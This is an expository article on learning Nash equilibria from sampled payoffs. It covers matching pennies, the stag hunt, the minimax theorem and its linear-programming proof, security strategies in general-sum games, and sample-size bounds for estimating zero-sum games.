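# Learning equilibria from samples in zero-sum and general-sum games: what the minimax theorem contributes

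## Games, equilibria and the data used to learn them

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In its simplest form, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. Textbook analysis starts from the full list of payoffs and works out which behaviour is stable. In practice, the list may be unavailable, and people have to learn about the game from data. An auction designer may have only a simulator that returns a noisy profit for each set of bidding rules, and an economist only a log of past bids.

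How well equilibria can be learned from samples depends a good deal on the type of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that every such game has a single value, a payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can hold them to. General-sum games do not restrict how the players' payoffs are related, so the theorem does not cover them, and they can have several equilibria with different payoffs.

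### Payoffs and strategies

One player picks a row i and the other picks a column j. The row player then gets Aᵢⱼ and the column player gets Bᵢⱼ, so two matrices describe the game. It is zero-sum when B = −A, and then A alone describes the game.

Matching pennies is the standard small example of a zero-sum game. Each player shows Heads or Tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

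| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's remark about hunters who abandon a deer to chase a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), an address on the social contract, uses the payoffs below. Catching a stag takes both hunters, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
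| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The two payoffs in a cell add up to 8, 3 or 6, so the hunters' interests partly coincide and the game is general-sum.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions: x for the row player, y for the column player. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. The players randomise independently, so the pair (i, j) comes up with probability xᵢyⱼ, and the expected payoffs are

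u₁(x, y) = Σᵢⱼ xᵢAᵢⱼyⱼ = xᵀAy and u₂(x, y) = xᵀBy.

If both hunters toss a fair coin, for instance, each expects (4 + 0 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5. Comparing strategies by expected payoff assumes that people choose between gambles this way. Osborne's textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2004) describes experiments in which a significant fraction of subjects chose between lotteries in ways that don't maximize expected payoff, whatever payoffs are assigned to the outcomes. Osborne still keeps the assumption, as does most of the field.

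### Best responses, equilibria and near-equilibria

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a fixed strategy of the opponent:

BR₁(y) = the set of x that maximise xᵀAy.

If the column player in matching pennies shows Heads with probability 0.6, the row player's only best response is Heads, which earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x\*, y\*) in which each strategy is a best response to the other:

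x\*ᵀAy\* ≥ xᵀAy\* for every x, and x\*ᵀBy\* ≥ x\*ᵀBy for every y.

Two hare hunters are in equilibrium, since one who switched to Stag alone would drop from 3 to 0.

Strategies learned from data will rarely satisfy these inequalities exactly, so one needs a measure of how badly a pair fails them. The Nash gap is the largest gain that any player could get by deviating alone:

Gap(x, y) = max{ maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy, maxⱼ (xᵀB)ⱼ − xᵀBy }.

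We only need to check pure deviations, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of its actions' payoffs and cannot exceed the best of them. When one hunter goes for the stag and the other for a hare, the stag hunter could gain 3 by switching and the hare hunter could gain 1, so the gap is the larger gain, 3.

An ε-equilibrium is a pair with Gap(x, y) ≤ ε. Suppose both hunters choose Stag with probability 0.8. Each then earns 3.2 from Stag, 3 from Hare and 3.16 from the mixture. Neither can gain more than 0.04 by switching, so the pair is a 0.04-equilibrium.

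"Regret" refers to two different quantities in this literature. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024), a survey of methods for building game models from simulations, uses it for the Nash gap of a strategy profile. In work on repeated play, it means how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single action in every past round.

### Solving the two games

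John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. Osborne gives a convenient test for finding one by hand. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when, for each player, all the actions played with positive probability earn the same expected payoff and no unused action earns more. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is the average of its actions' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, so if one action in the mixture earned less than another, moving probability from the first to the second would raise the player's expected payoff.

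In matching pennies, the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If the column player shows Heads with probability q, the row player expects 2q − 1 from Heads and 1 − 2q from Tails. If q > 1/2, the row player always shows Heads, so the column player should always show Tails, which contradicts q > 1/2. The same argument with Heads and Tails swapped rules out q < 1/2, so q = 1/2. The column player mixes only if Heads and Tails give them the same expected payoff, so the row player must also show Heads with probability 1/2. This is the only equilibrium, and both players expect 0.

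The stag hunt comes out differently. Against an opponent who chooses Stag with probability q, Stag earns 4q and Hare earns 3 whatever happens. Stag is better when q > 3/4, Hare is better when q < 3/4, and at exactly 3/4 the two are equal. A hunter who is certain to choose one action therefore has a partner whose only best response is the same action, and a hunter who mixes must face a partner at exactly 3/4. This leaves three equilibria:

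- both choose Stag, and each gets 4;
- both choose Hare, and each gets 3;
- both choose Stag with probability 3/4, and each expects 3.

On average, the mixed equilibrium is no better for the hunters than catching hares. They catch a stag in 9/16 of hunts, but in another 6/16 one of them catches nothing.

Osborne sets the same game as an exercise about two people who can complete a task only if both make an effort at cost c. Completing it is worth 1 to each. In his mixed equilibrium, each person makes the effort with probability c, so, counterintuitively, a higher cost makes effort more likely. This happens because each player's mixture has to keep the other indifferent, and when effort costs more, the other is indifferent only if the first is more likely to make it. With c = 3/4, multiplying his payoffs by 4 and adding 3 gives the stag hunt's table.

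We can know every payoff exactly and still not know which equilibrium two actual hunters will reach. Skyrms points out that a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare should hunt hare, since hunting stag would then earn only 2 on average. Hunters who trust each other can do better by both hunting stag.

### Three kinds of data

Noisy payoff samples are the most controlled kind of data. The learner chooses a pair of actions, and a simulator or an experiment returns the payoffs with random error. Repeating this for every pair and averaging the results produces a payoff table called an empirical game. *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013), a paper on how many payoffs a learner must look up, distinguishes this noisy model from one in which each query returns the exact payoff. The number of queries depends on how many cells of the table the learner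 must look at and, when payoffs are noisy, on how many times it must sample each one. Even with more sampling, as Wellman and colleagues stress, the simulator is only a model of the real situation, and the empirical game usually covers only some of the strategies that players could use.

In other settings the learner is one of the players and gets data by playing rounds. After each round the learner sees the payoff of the action they took or, with richer feedback, what each of their actions would have earned. These rounds count, so bad choices made while learning lower the learner's total payoff. The opponent may also adapt during play, so the payoffs may not be repeated draws from one fixed distribution.

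The third kind of data is a record of other people's play, over which the learner has no control. Some logs include payoffs, while others contain only actions. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies an example of the second case, in which two players repeatedly play an equilibrium of an unknown game and the learner sees independent draws of their action pairs. The recorded behaviour limits what the learner can infer. If two players in a stag hunt always hunt hares, even a thousand rounds with every payoff recorded give no information about the payoff from hunting the stag together.

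### What one average reveals

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, bounds how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its expectation. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for sums; dividing by n gives the version for averages. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent samples of one payoff μ, all lying between a and b, and let X̄ be their average. Then for every ε > 0

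P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε² / (b − a)²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for n gives a sample size:

n ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Suppose the noise moves each sampled payoff by at most 1 in either direction, so that b − a = 2. Estimating a payoff to within 0.1 with probability 95% then takes 738 samples. Halving the error to 0.05 takes four times as many, 2,952, whereas cutting the failure probability from 5% to 1% with the error still at 0.1 takes only 1,060.

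Rough payoff estimates are often enough to identify an equilibrium. Whether "both choose Stag" is an equilibrium depends on whether the payoff of 4 for choosing Stag exceeds the payoff of 3 for deviating, and sample averages that are each off by less than 0.5 preserve that order. With thirty samples, one average is within 0.5 of the true payoff with probability 95%.

The noise need not be bounded. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derive the interval X̄ ± σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n). When σ = 1, this interval has the same width as the one Hoeffding's inequality gives for b − a = 2. Independence of the samples matters more than bounded noise, and an opponent who adapts can break that independence.

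Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in one estimated payoff, so a game with many payoffs needs a way to combine the bounds. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) applies the inequality to each cell of the payoff table. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the chance of an error of ε or more in a cell after n samples is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). The paper then multiplies the cells' success probabilities. Such guarantees tend to be conservative. In *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) tested sampling algorithms on synthetic games and got accurate estimates more often than their theory predicted.

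### What there is to estimate

An estimand is the quantity that an estimate is meant to recover. "Learning the equilibrium" can refer to at least five estimands. Most of them are nearly the same in matching pennies, but they differ in the stag hunt.

| Estimand | Matching pennies | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| The value | 0 | None: equilibrium payoffs are 4 and 3 |
| One equilibrium | Both play 1/2 | Any of the three |
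| The whole set of equilibria | Both play 1/2 | All three |
| The equilibrium actually played | Both play 1/2 | Depends on the hunters |
| The payoffs | One matrix | Two matrices |

The value is a single number, and a good estimate of it may not be enough to find an optimal strategy. For example, matching pennies and a game in which every payoff is 0 both have value 0, but every strategy is optimal in the second game, while only an even mix of heads and tails is optimal in matching pennies.

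When the goal is to find one equilibrium, the Nash gap measures success. A method that returns "both choose Hare" has a gap of zero and so succeeds, even though the hunters could have received 4 each.

An estimate of the whole set of equilibria can leave out true equilibria or include false ones. The guarantees of Areyan Viqueira and colleagues address both mistakes. With high probability, every equilibrium of the true game is an approximate equilibrium of the empirical game, and every approximate equilibrium of the empirical game is an approximate equilibrium of the true one.

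Which equilibrium people play depends on them as well as on their payoffs. In the stag hunt, no number of payoff samples can determine which one they play, so the learner needs some record of their behaviour.

When the goal is to estimate payoffs, payoff samples measure them directly, but actions alone leave them badly underdetermined. Barbara and colleagues note that a matrix of zeros is compatible with any equilibrium, since a player who always gets 0 never gains by deviating. Osborne's effort game and the stag hunt have different payoffs but the same equilibria, so no one could tell them apart from a log of equilibrium actions. Barbara and colleagues therefore estimate the whole set of payoff matrices that fit the observed strategies.

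### The minimax theorem and the minimax rate

The word minimax also names an idea in statistics that does not require the game under study to be zero-sum. A minimax rate is the best error that any estimator can guarantee in the worst case:

min over estimators of (max over possible truths of the expected error).

*High-Dimensional Statistics* illustrates the minimax rate with a linear model that has d unknown coefficients and n observations. One estimator keeps the expected squared error below a constant times d/n whatever the true coefficients are. For any estimator, some true coefficients make that error at least a smaller constant times d/n, so the minimax rate is d/n. Estimating one payoff is the case d = 1, where the squared error is of order 1/n and the error itself is of order 1/√n. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same order for a plain average, so no method can improve on averaging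 by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Barbara and colleagues prove minimax rates for recovering payoffs in both zero-sum and general-sum games, even though no minimax theorem holds for the players in the general-sum case.

The two ideas are linked. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes a common proof method that treats estimation as a zero-sum game between a statistician, who picks a decision rule, and Nature, which picks a probability distribution over the possible truths. If this game has a Nash equilibrium, the statistician's half is a minimax rule, and Nature's half is a "least favorable" prior against which that rule is a best response. Such an equilibrium is not guaranteed. The standard theorem assumes finitely many possible truths and lets the statistician randomise, and *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) gives an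 example with infinitely many truths in which the theorem's conclusion fails. The two hunters whose payoffs the statistician is estimating are playing a separate game, which can be general-sum even though the game against Nature is zero-sum.

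## What the minimax theorem guarantees and where it stops

In 1928 von Neumann proved that a player in a finite two-player zero-sum game loses nothing by announcing a mixed strategy before the opponent chooses. If A is the matrix of the row player's payoffs, then

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = v.

On the left side, the row player commits to x, and the column player sees x and picks the reply that gives the row player the least payoff. On the right side, the column player commits first and the row player replies. The number v is the value of the game.

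The left side can never exceed the right, because replying is at least as good as committing first. The two sides can be far apart when players must announce a single action. In matching pennies, the row player loses 1 after announcing Heads but wins 1 after hearing the column player announce Heads. Announcing a plan to choose by a fair coin toss is no disadvantage, since the opponent learns the probabilities but not how the coin landed.

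The Pursue–Evade game has a less obvious value. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *How do people play against Nash opponents in games*, used it in an experiment. The table lists the row player's payoffs, which equal the column player's losses.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Right** | 0 | 2 |

If the row player chooses Left with probability p, their average payoff is p when the column player chooses Left and 2(1 − p) when the column player chooses Right. The smaller of these two numbers is largest at p = 2/3, where both are 2/3. By the same arithmetic, if the column player chooses Left with probability 2/3, the row player's average payoff is at most 2/3, so the value of the game is 2/3.

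### A proof by linear programming

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, gives the usual derivation of the theorem from the theory of such programs. The row player looks for the largest u, and the column player for the smallest v, that satisfy

(xᵀA)ⱼ ≥ u for every column j, and (Ay)ᵢ ≤ v for every row i,

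where x and y are probability distributions. Adding a constant to every payoff shifts u and v by that constant and leaves the best strategies as they were, so we can take all payoffs to be positive. Now divide through, writing w = x/u and z = y/v. The entries of w add up to 1/u and those of z to 1/v, so the players' problems become:

- row player: minimise Σwᵢ subject to wᵀA ≥ 1 in every column and w ≥ 0;
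- column player: maximise Σzⱼ subject to Az ≤ 1 in every row and z ≥ 0.

Any w and z that meet these constraints satisfy

Σzⱼ ≤ wᵀAz ≤ Σwᵢ,

because each entry of wᵀA is at least 1 and each entry of Az is at most 1. This is weak duality, and it restates the easy half of the theorem. Strong duality is the hard half: when both programs have solutions that meet their constraints, the best totals are equal. Here z = 0 meets the column player's constraints and any large enough w meets the row player's, so 1/u = 1/v and therefore u = v.

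In Pursue–Evade, the column player's constraints are z₁ ≤ 1 and 2z₂ ≤ 1, so the largest possible z₁ + z₂ is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. The game's value is therefore 2/3, and multiplying z by 2/3 gives the strategy (2/3, 1/3).

Strong duality follows from the Lemma of Farkas, which says that if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, then some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. If the two totals could not be equal, the constraints on w and z, together with Σwᵢ ≤ Σzⱼ, would have no solution, and the lemma would give such a weighted sum. Von Stengel shows that its weights would give either a pair that violates weak duality or a direction in which one total improves without limit, which weak duality also rules out.

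Von Neumann did not originally prove the theorem this way. The historian Kjeldsen read the 1928 paper and found that the proof neither uses fixed points nor solves a system of linear inequalities, although later writers had described it in both ways. The link to linear programming dates from October 1947, when George Dantzig described his new linear programs to von Neumann, who explained duality to him and conjectured that it was equivalent to the minimax theorem. Dantzig's derivation of duality from the minimax theorem had a gap, which Ilan Adler closed in 2013. Von Stengel gives a more direct repair.

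### What follows from having one value

Let (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) be two equilibria of a zero-sum game. Then

x₁ᵀAy₁ ≥ x₂ᵀAy₁ ≥ x₂ᵀAy₂ ≥ x₁ᵀAy₂ ≥ x₁ᵀAy₁.

Against y₁, the row player cannot gain by replacing x₁ with x₂. Against x₂, the column player cannot gain by replacing y₂ with y₁. The remaining steps repeat the argument with the equilibria swapped. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. Therefore x₁ earns as much against y₂ as the best response x₂ does, and y₂ holds x₁ to the same payoff as the best response y₁ does, so (x₁, y₂) is also an equilibrium. This property, called interchangeability, means that two players who have each found an equilibrium strategy do not need to agree on which equilibrium they are playing.

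Every equilibrium has payoff v. At an equilibrium (x\*, y\*), the row player gets the most possible against y\*, which is at least the right side of the theorem. The column player holds the row player to the least possible given x\*, which is at most the left side. Both sides equal v, so the payoff is v, x\* guarantees it, and y\* prevents the row player from getting more. Both strategies are therefore optimal. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves this optimality by contradiction: if another strategy guaranteed a player more, that player could gain by switching to it, so the original pair would not be an equilibrium. Conversely, any two optimal strategies form an equilibrium, since neither player can improve on v by changing strategy alone.

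The row player's optimal strategies are the distributions x with (xᵀA)ⱼ ≥ v for every j. If two strategies satisfy these inequalities, any average of them does too, so the set is convex. In the stag hunt, however, "always Stag" and "always Hare" are both equilibrium strategies, but their average, which plays each with probability 1/2, is not.

We can also check each strategy on its own. For a row strategy x and a column strategy y, compute

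low(x) = minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ and high(y) = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ.

The row player can guarantee low(x) by playing x, and the column player can hold the row player to at most high(y) by playing y, so low(x) ≤ v ≤ high(y). In Pursue–Evade, x = (0.6, 0.4) earns 0.6 against Left and 0.8 against Right, so low(x) = 0.6. Against y = (0.7, 0.3), the two rows earn 0.7 and 0.6, so high(y) = 0.7. We therefore know, without solving the game, that its value lies between 0.6 and 0.7.

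The distance between the two bounds, here 0.1, is the duality gap, and it equals the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. The pair (x, y) has a payoff of 0.66, so the row player could gain 0.04 and the column player 0.06. Since v lies between the bounds, a gap of 0.1 proves that each strategy guarantees its player a result within 0.1 of v, the best that player can guarantee. When the payoffs are estimated from samples, the bounds also have sampling error.

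In a zero-sum game, a small Nash gap also keeps the payoff close to the value v, and the duality gap is the sum of one term for each player. Neither property holds in the stag hunt. Its equilibria all have zero Nash gap but not all the same payoff, and "always Stag" cannot be evaluated on its own, because it is optimal against a stag hunter but earns nothing against a hare hunter.

### Many optimal strategies

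The theorem guarantees a unique value, but a player may have more than one optimal strategy. For example, if the column player in matching pennies may also sit out, with no money changing hands, then sitting out and playing heads or tails with equal probability are both optimal for that player.

| | Heads | Tails | Sit out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

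The value is still 0, and the row player's only optimal strategy is still to toss a fair coin. The column player plays optimally by choosing Heads and Tails with probability t each and sitting out the rest of the time, for any t from 0 (never playing) to 1/2 (always tossing a fair coin).

A small change in payoffs can cause a large change in the column player's optimal strategy. If sitting out lowers the column player's payoff by 0.01, the only optimal strategy is never to sit out, but if it raises the payoff by 0.01, the only optimal strategy is always to sit out. The value of the game changes by at most 0.01 in either case. So someone who measures the payoffs with a little noise can estimate the value accurately and still be far from the true optimal strategy.

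### When interests are not opposed

The theorem depends on the game being zero-sum, but a player in a general-sum game can still ask how much they can guarantee against any opponent. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, call this number the security level and point out that it is the value of an auxiliary zero-sum game, where the player keeps their own payoffs and faces an opponent who only wants to reduce them. The minimax theorem covers the auxiliary game, so the security level is one well-defined number in any finite two-player game.

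In the stag hunt, a player who hunts stag with probability p gets 3(1 − p) if the other hunts hare. This guaranteed payoff is largest at p = 0, so the security level is 3. The other player can hold them to 3, for instance by always hunting hare, but has no reason to. In the equilibrium where both hunt stag, each gets 4.

In every finite two-player game, each player's equilibrium payoff is at least their security level. A player could get that much by switching to their security strategy, and their equilibrium strategy must do at least as well against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. In a zero-sum game, this lower bound is also an upper bound, because the row player gets at least v, the column player gets at least −v, and their payoffs add up to zero. In the stag hunt, the hunters' security levels add up to 6, but hunting stag together yields 8 in total, and the theorem doesn't determine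 who gets the remaining 2 or whether anyone does.

Combining strategies from different equilibria can also leave a player below their security level. If one hunter plays Stag from one equilibrium and the other plays Hare from another, the hunter who plays Stag gets 0. But Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that any combination of security strategies gives each player at least their security level.

A general-sum game can have the same interchangeable equilibria as a zero-sum game without having a single equilibrium payoff. For example, suppose that in the sit-out game an outsider pays the row player 1 whenever the column player sits out. The bonus does not depend on what the row player does, so the best responses stay the same, and so do the equilibria, which are still interchangeable. But the row player's equilibrium payoff is now 1 − 2t, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Hargreaves Heap and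 Seven call games that differ only by terms like this bonus strategically equivalent.

### When there are more than two players

Adding a player can make any game zero-sum. For example, the stag hunt becomes zero-sum with a third player who has only one action and receives minus the sum of the hunters' payoffs: −8 when they both hunt stag, −6 when they both hunt hare and −3 otherwise. This doesn't change the hunters' incentives, so all three equilibria remain, and the hunters still get more in the stag equilibrium than in the hare equilibrium. The same construction works for any two-player game, so equilibrium payoffs in three-player zero-sum games are no more guaranteed to be unique than those in two-player games in general.

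*On zero-sum game formulation of non zero-sum game* (2018) uses a version of this construction in which the extra player also chooses a variable, whose best setting does not depend on the others. The paper then applies Maurice Sion's 1958 generalisation of the minimax theorem to each original player paired with the extra one. This shows that an equilibrium exists under the paper's conditions, but it does not establish a common value for all the players.

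The minimax equality can fail with three active players. Suppose a thief picks one of two doors, and two guards each pick a door without consulting each other. They catch the thief only if both are at the thief's door. The thief gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, and the guards split the loss. If the thief commits first, the best option is a fair coin toss, and both guards can go to Door 1 and catch the thief half the time. If the guards commit first to independent coin tosses, both are at a given door only a quarter of the time, and the thief escapes with probability 3/4. No other independent choices do better, because if the guards go to Door 1 with probabilities p and q, the chances of both being at each door are pq and (1 − p)(1 − q), whose product is at most 1/16, so the smaller chance is at most 1/4.

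The thief can thus guarantee 1/2 when committing first and 3/4 when replying. The gap closes if the guards can share a coin toss and go to the same door, since they then act as a single player and the two-player theorem applies.

*Arbitrage Pricing of Multi-person Game Contingent Claims* (2014) uses the term "optimal equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium in which every player can guarantee their equilibrium payoff whatever the others do. In two-player zero-sum games, every Nash equilibrium is optimal in this sense. With more players, a Nash equilibrium need not be optimal, as with the equilibrium in which everyone hunts stag in the three-player stag hunt. Some larger games keep more of the two-player structure, notably zero-sum games on networks, in which each player plays a separate two-player game against each neighbour.

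### When there are infinitely many strategies

In an example Abraham Wald published in 1945, two players each name a whole number, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. Whatever distribution one player announces, the other can name a number that beats it with probability as close to 1 as they like. So the left side of the minimax equation is −1 and the right side is 1.

Restricting the choices to a bounded interval is not enough. In 1957 Sion and Philip Wolfe described a game in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1, x for the row player and y for the column player. The row player gets

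- −1 if x < y < x + 1/2;
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2;
- 1 otherwise.

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, describe a game as a battle on two fields. Each player divides one unit of force between the fields, and the column player has an extra half unit that must stay in the second. The larger force on each field wins that field.

The row player can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. The column player can hold the row player to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Sion and Wolfe proved that neither can do better, so the two bounds differ by 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21. The duality gap of any pair of strategies is at least this large, so some player can always gain at least 1/21 by deviating, and the game has no ε-equilibrium for ε < 1/21.

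The payoff jumps when y crosses x or x + 1/2, and each player wants to be just below 1/2 and closer to it than the other. Khan and colleagues replace the interval with very fine finite sets of numbers, where the minimax theorem applies, and find that the value depends on which sets they use. When both players have the same numbers available, the value is 2/5. If the column player has a number closer to 1/2 from below than any the row player has, the value is 1/3. Repeating their calculation with the row player closer gives 3/7. A learner who samples this game on a grid will get a precise value for that grid, but a finer grid can give a different one.

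Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if mixed strategies may be finitely additive, meaning that probabilities add up over finitely many separate events but need not do so over infinitely many. Such a strategy can put all its probability "just below 1/2" without putting any on a particular number. The value of the game may not be unique, however. The Sion–Wolfe game has equilibria of this kind with values 2/5 and 1/3. They conclude that many game theorists are mistaken to expect a single value from zero-sum games when the strategies form a continuum.

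Jean Ville showed in 1938 that zero-sum games on the unit interval have equilibria if the payoffs are continuous, and Irving Glicksberg extended this result in 1952. Even the Sion–Wolfe game has a value if every tie counts as a win for the same player.

### Security or equilibrium?

In zero-sum games, security strategies and equilibrium strategies are the same. In general-sum games they can differ, and game theorists have argued about which a rational player should use. The dispute is sharpest in what Harsanyi called unprofitable games, where each player's equilibrium payoff is only their security level, but their equilibrium strategy does not guarantee that payoff. Shachat and Swarthout's Gamble–Safe game is a simple example.

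| | Gamble | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Gamble** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Safe** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose Gamble half the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1. Choosing Safe guarantees the same payoff. The equilibrium strategy is riskier, because a row player who uses it gets only 1/2 on average if the column player chooses Safe.

Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, recounts that Harsanyi (1966) held that players in such games should use their security strategies. Aumann and Maschler (1972) did not know what to recommend but found security strategies preferable. Aumann wrote in 1985 that he could hardly see why players would use the equilibrium strategies. *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (Aumann and Maschler, 1972) also questions the usual advice for zero-sum games with several moves. In these games, a strategy that is optimal at the outset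 may no longer be a security strategy at a later decision point, although it remains part of an equilibrium.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that a player can compute a security strategy efficiently from their own payoffs alone, without having to guess which equilibrium the other player has in mind.

The main objection to security strategies is that when both players use them, one may gain by deviating. In Gamble–Safe, a column player who expects the row player to choose Safe should gamble and get 2. The row player should then gamble too, and the column player should return to Safe. Only the mixed equilibrium stops this cycle. The case for security is therefore strongest when a player has little idea what the opponent will do, and it weakens as the player's predictions improve.

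Ismail gives another objection, starting from a game whose equilibrium and security payoffs are both 3 for one player and 4 for the other. Each player is then given an extra action called "trick". A player who uses it gets 0, and the opponent loses a tiny amount unless they use it too. The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because a player who switched to trick would get 0 instead of 3 or 4. But trick is now the security strategy, since it guarantees 0 and every other strategy risks the tiny loss. The guarantees fall from 3 and 4 to 0 because each player guards against a threat that the opponent would lose a lot by carrying out. Ismail proposes a compromise in which players guard only against deviations that would benefit the opponent.

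Hargreaves Heap and Seven reopened the argument by comparing the payoffs players actually receive, using a symmetric game with three actions as their example. *Maximin vs Nash* (Seven, 2026), a post to a decision theory mailing list, gives the full table.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| **y** | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| **z** | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

The only equilibrium gives each player 5.75. The security strategy plays y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8, and guarantees 5.5, but when both players use it, each gets 6.125. The economist Karl Schlag replied that a security payoff could not exceed an equilibrium payoff. Seven answered that this is true of the guaranteed payoff but not of what players get when both use security strategies. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that whenever each player has at least two actions and one has at least three,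 there are games in which both players get more from their security strategies than from any equilibrium, even after small changes in payoffs.

Still, a player who expects the opponent to use the security strategy in this game can get 7.625 by always choosing y, so the 6.125 requires that neither player exploit the other's caution. *Further thoughts on the minimax principle* (Eilon, 1973) similarly argues that players in non-zero-sum games can do better than their security payoffs, but that this takes restraint and cooperation.

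Experiments show that people follow neither recommendation consistently. In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) tested two such games, and neither recommendation accounted for more than 53% of choices in either. Shachat and Swarthout had 60 students play 200 rounds each, half of them in Pursue–Evade and half in Gamble–Safe. From round 24 on, they secretly replaced each student's opponent with a computer that played the equilibrium strategy. Over the last 100 rounds, 21 of the 30 Gamble–Safe players departed significantly from equal mixing, and 16 leaned significantly towards Safe. In Pursue–Evade, where the cautious and equilibrium strategies are the same, 20 of 30 still departed from equilibrium.

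These players lost nothing on average by departing from the equilibrium, because every mixture earns the same against an opponent who plays it. The results are therefore little evidence of which strategy is rational. They do show that a log of choices may not be enough to recover the equilibrium strategies, even when the game is zero-sum and has a single equilibrium.

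## Estimating a zero-sum game from noisy payoffs

A learner who can sample payoffs directly can build an empirical game, solve it and play the solution. Statisticians call this a plug-in method because it uses estimates in place of the true payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, a short calculation bounds how much the learner can lose by using the estimates.

### From payoff errors to a guarantee

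Let A be the true payoff matrix and Â the empirical one, and suppose that every entry of Â is within ε of the true payoff. Then for any mixed strategies x and y,

|xᵀÂy − xᵀAy| = |Σᵢⱼ xᵢyⱼ(Âᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)| ≤ ε,

because the middle expression is a weighted average of errors that are each at most ε.

Write v for the true value and v̂ for the value of the empirical game. A strategy x\* that is optimal in the true game earns at least v there against any y, so it earns at least v − ε in the empirical game. Since v̂ is the most that any row strategy can guarantee in the empirical game, v̂ ≥ v − ε. The same argument with the games swapped gives v ≥ v̂ − ε, so

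|v̂ − v| ≤ ε.

The value is thus a Lipschitz function of the payoffs with constant 1, meaning it never changes by more than the largest change in a payoff.

Now let x̂ be optimal in the empirical game. For every column strategy y,

x̂ᵀAy ≥ x̂ᵀÂy − ε ≥ v̂ − ε ≥ v − 2ε.

So x̂ earns at least the value minus 2ε against any opponent, even one who knows the true payoffs and x̂. The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose the column player has only one action and the two rows pay 0.5 and 0.4. If the estimates are 0.05 too low for the better row and 0.05 too high for the worse one, both rows appear to pay 0.45. A learner who picks the worse row loses 0.1, which is 2ε.

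Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, prove that when both players use their empirical solutions x̂ and ŷ, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating. Comparing both strategies with the empirical game's value v̂ gives a slightly stronger result. In the true game, x̂ guarantees at least v̂ − ε and ŷ concedes at most v̂ + ε, so the duality gap is at most 2ε. This gap is the sum of the two strategies' shortfalls from optimal, so if one falls short by the full 2ε, the other is optimal.

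Every strategy that is optimal in the true game guarantees at least v̂ − 2ε in the empirical game, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*. A learner who wants the whole optimal set can therefore keep every strategy that meets this bound, but will also keep some that are only nearly optimal. In general-sum games, uniformly accurate payoffs also lead to approximate equilibria, but not to a single value.

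### A 10 by 10 game

Suppose each player has ten actions and every sampled payoff lies between 0 and 1. The learner wants all 100 averages to be within 0.05 of the truth with probability 95%. The chance that at least one average fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, a rule known as the union bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, n samples per entry are enough if

100 × 2exp(−2n × 0.05²) ≤ 0.05, that is, n ≥ ln(4,000)/0.005 ≈ 1,659.

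This comes to about 166,000 samples in all. With probability at least 95%, the resulting strategy guarantees a payoff within 0.1 of the value.

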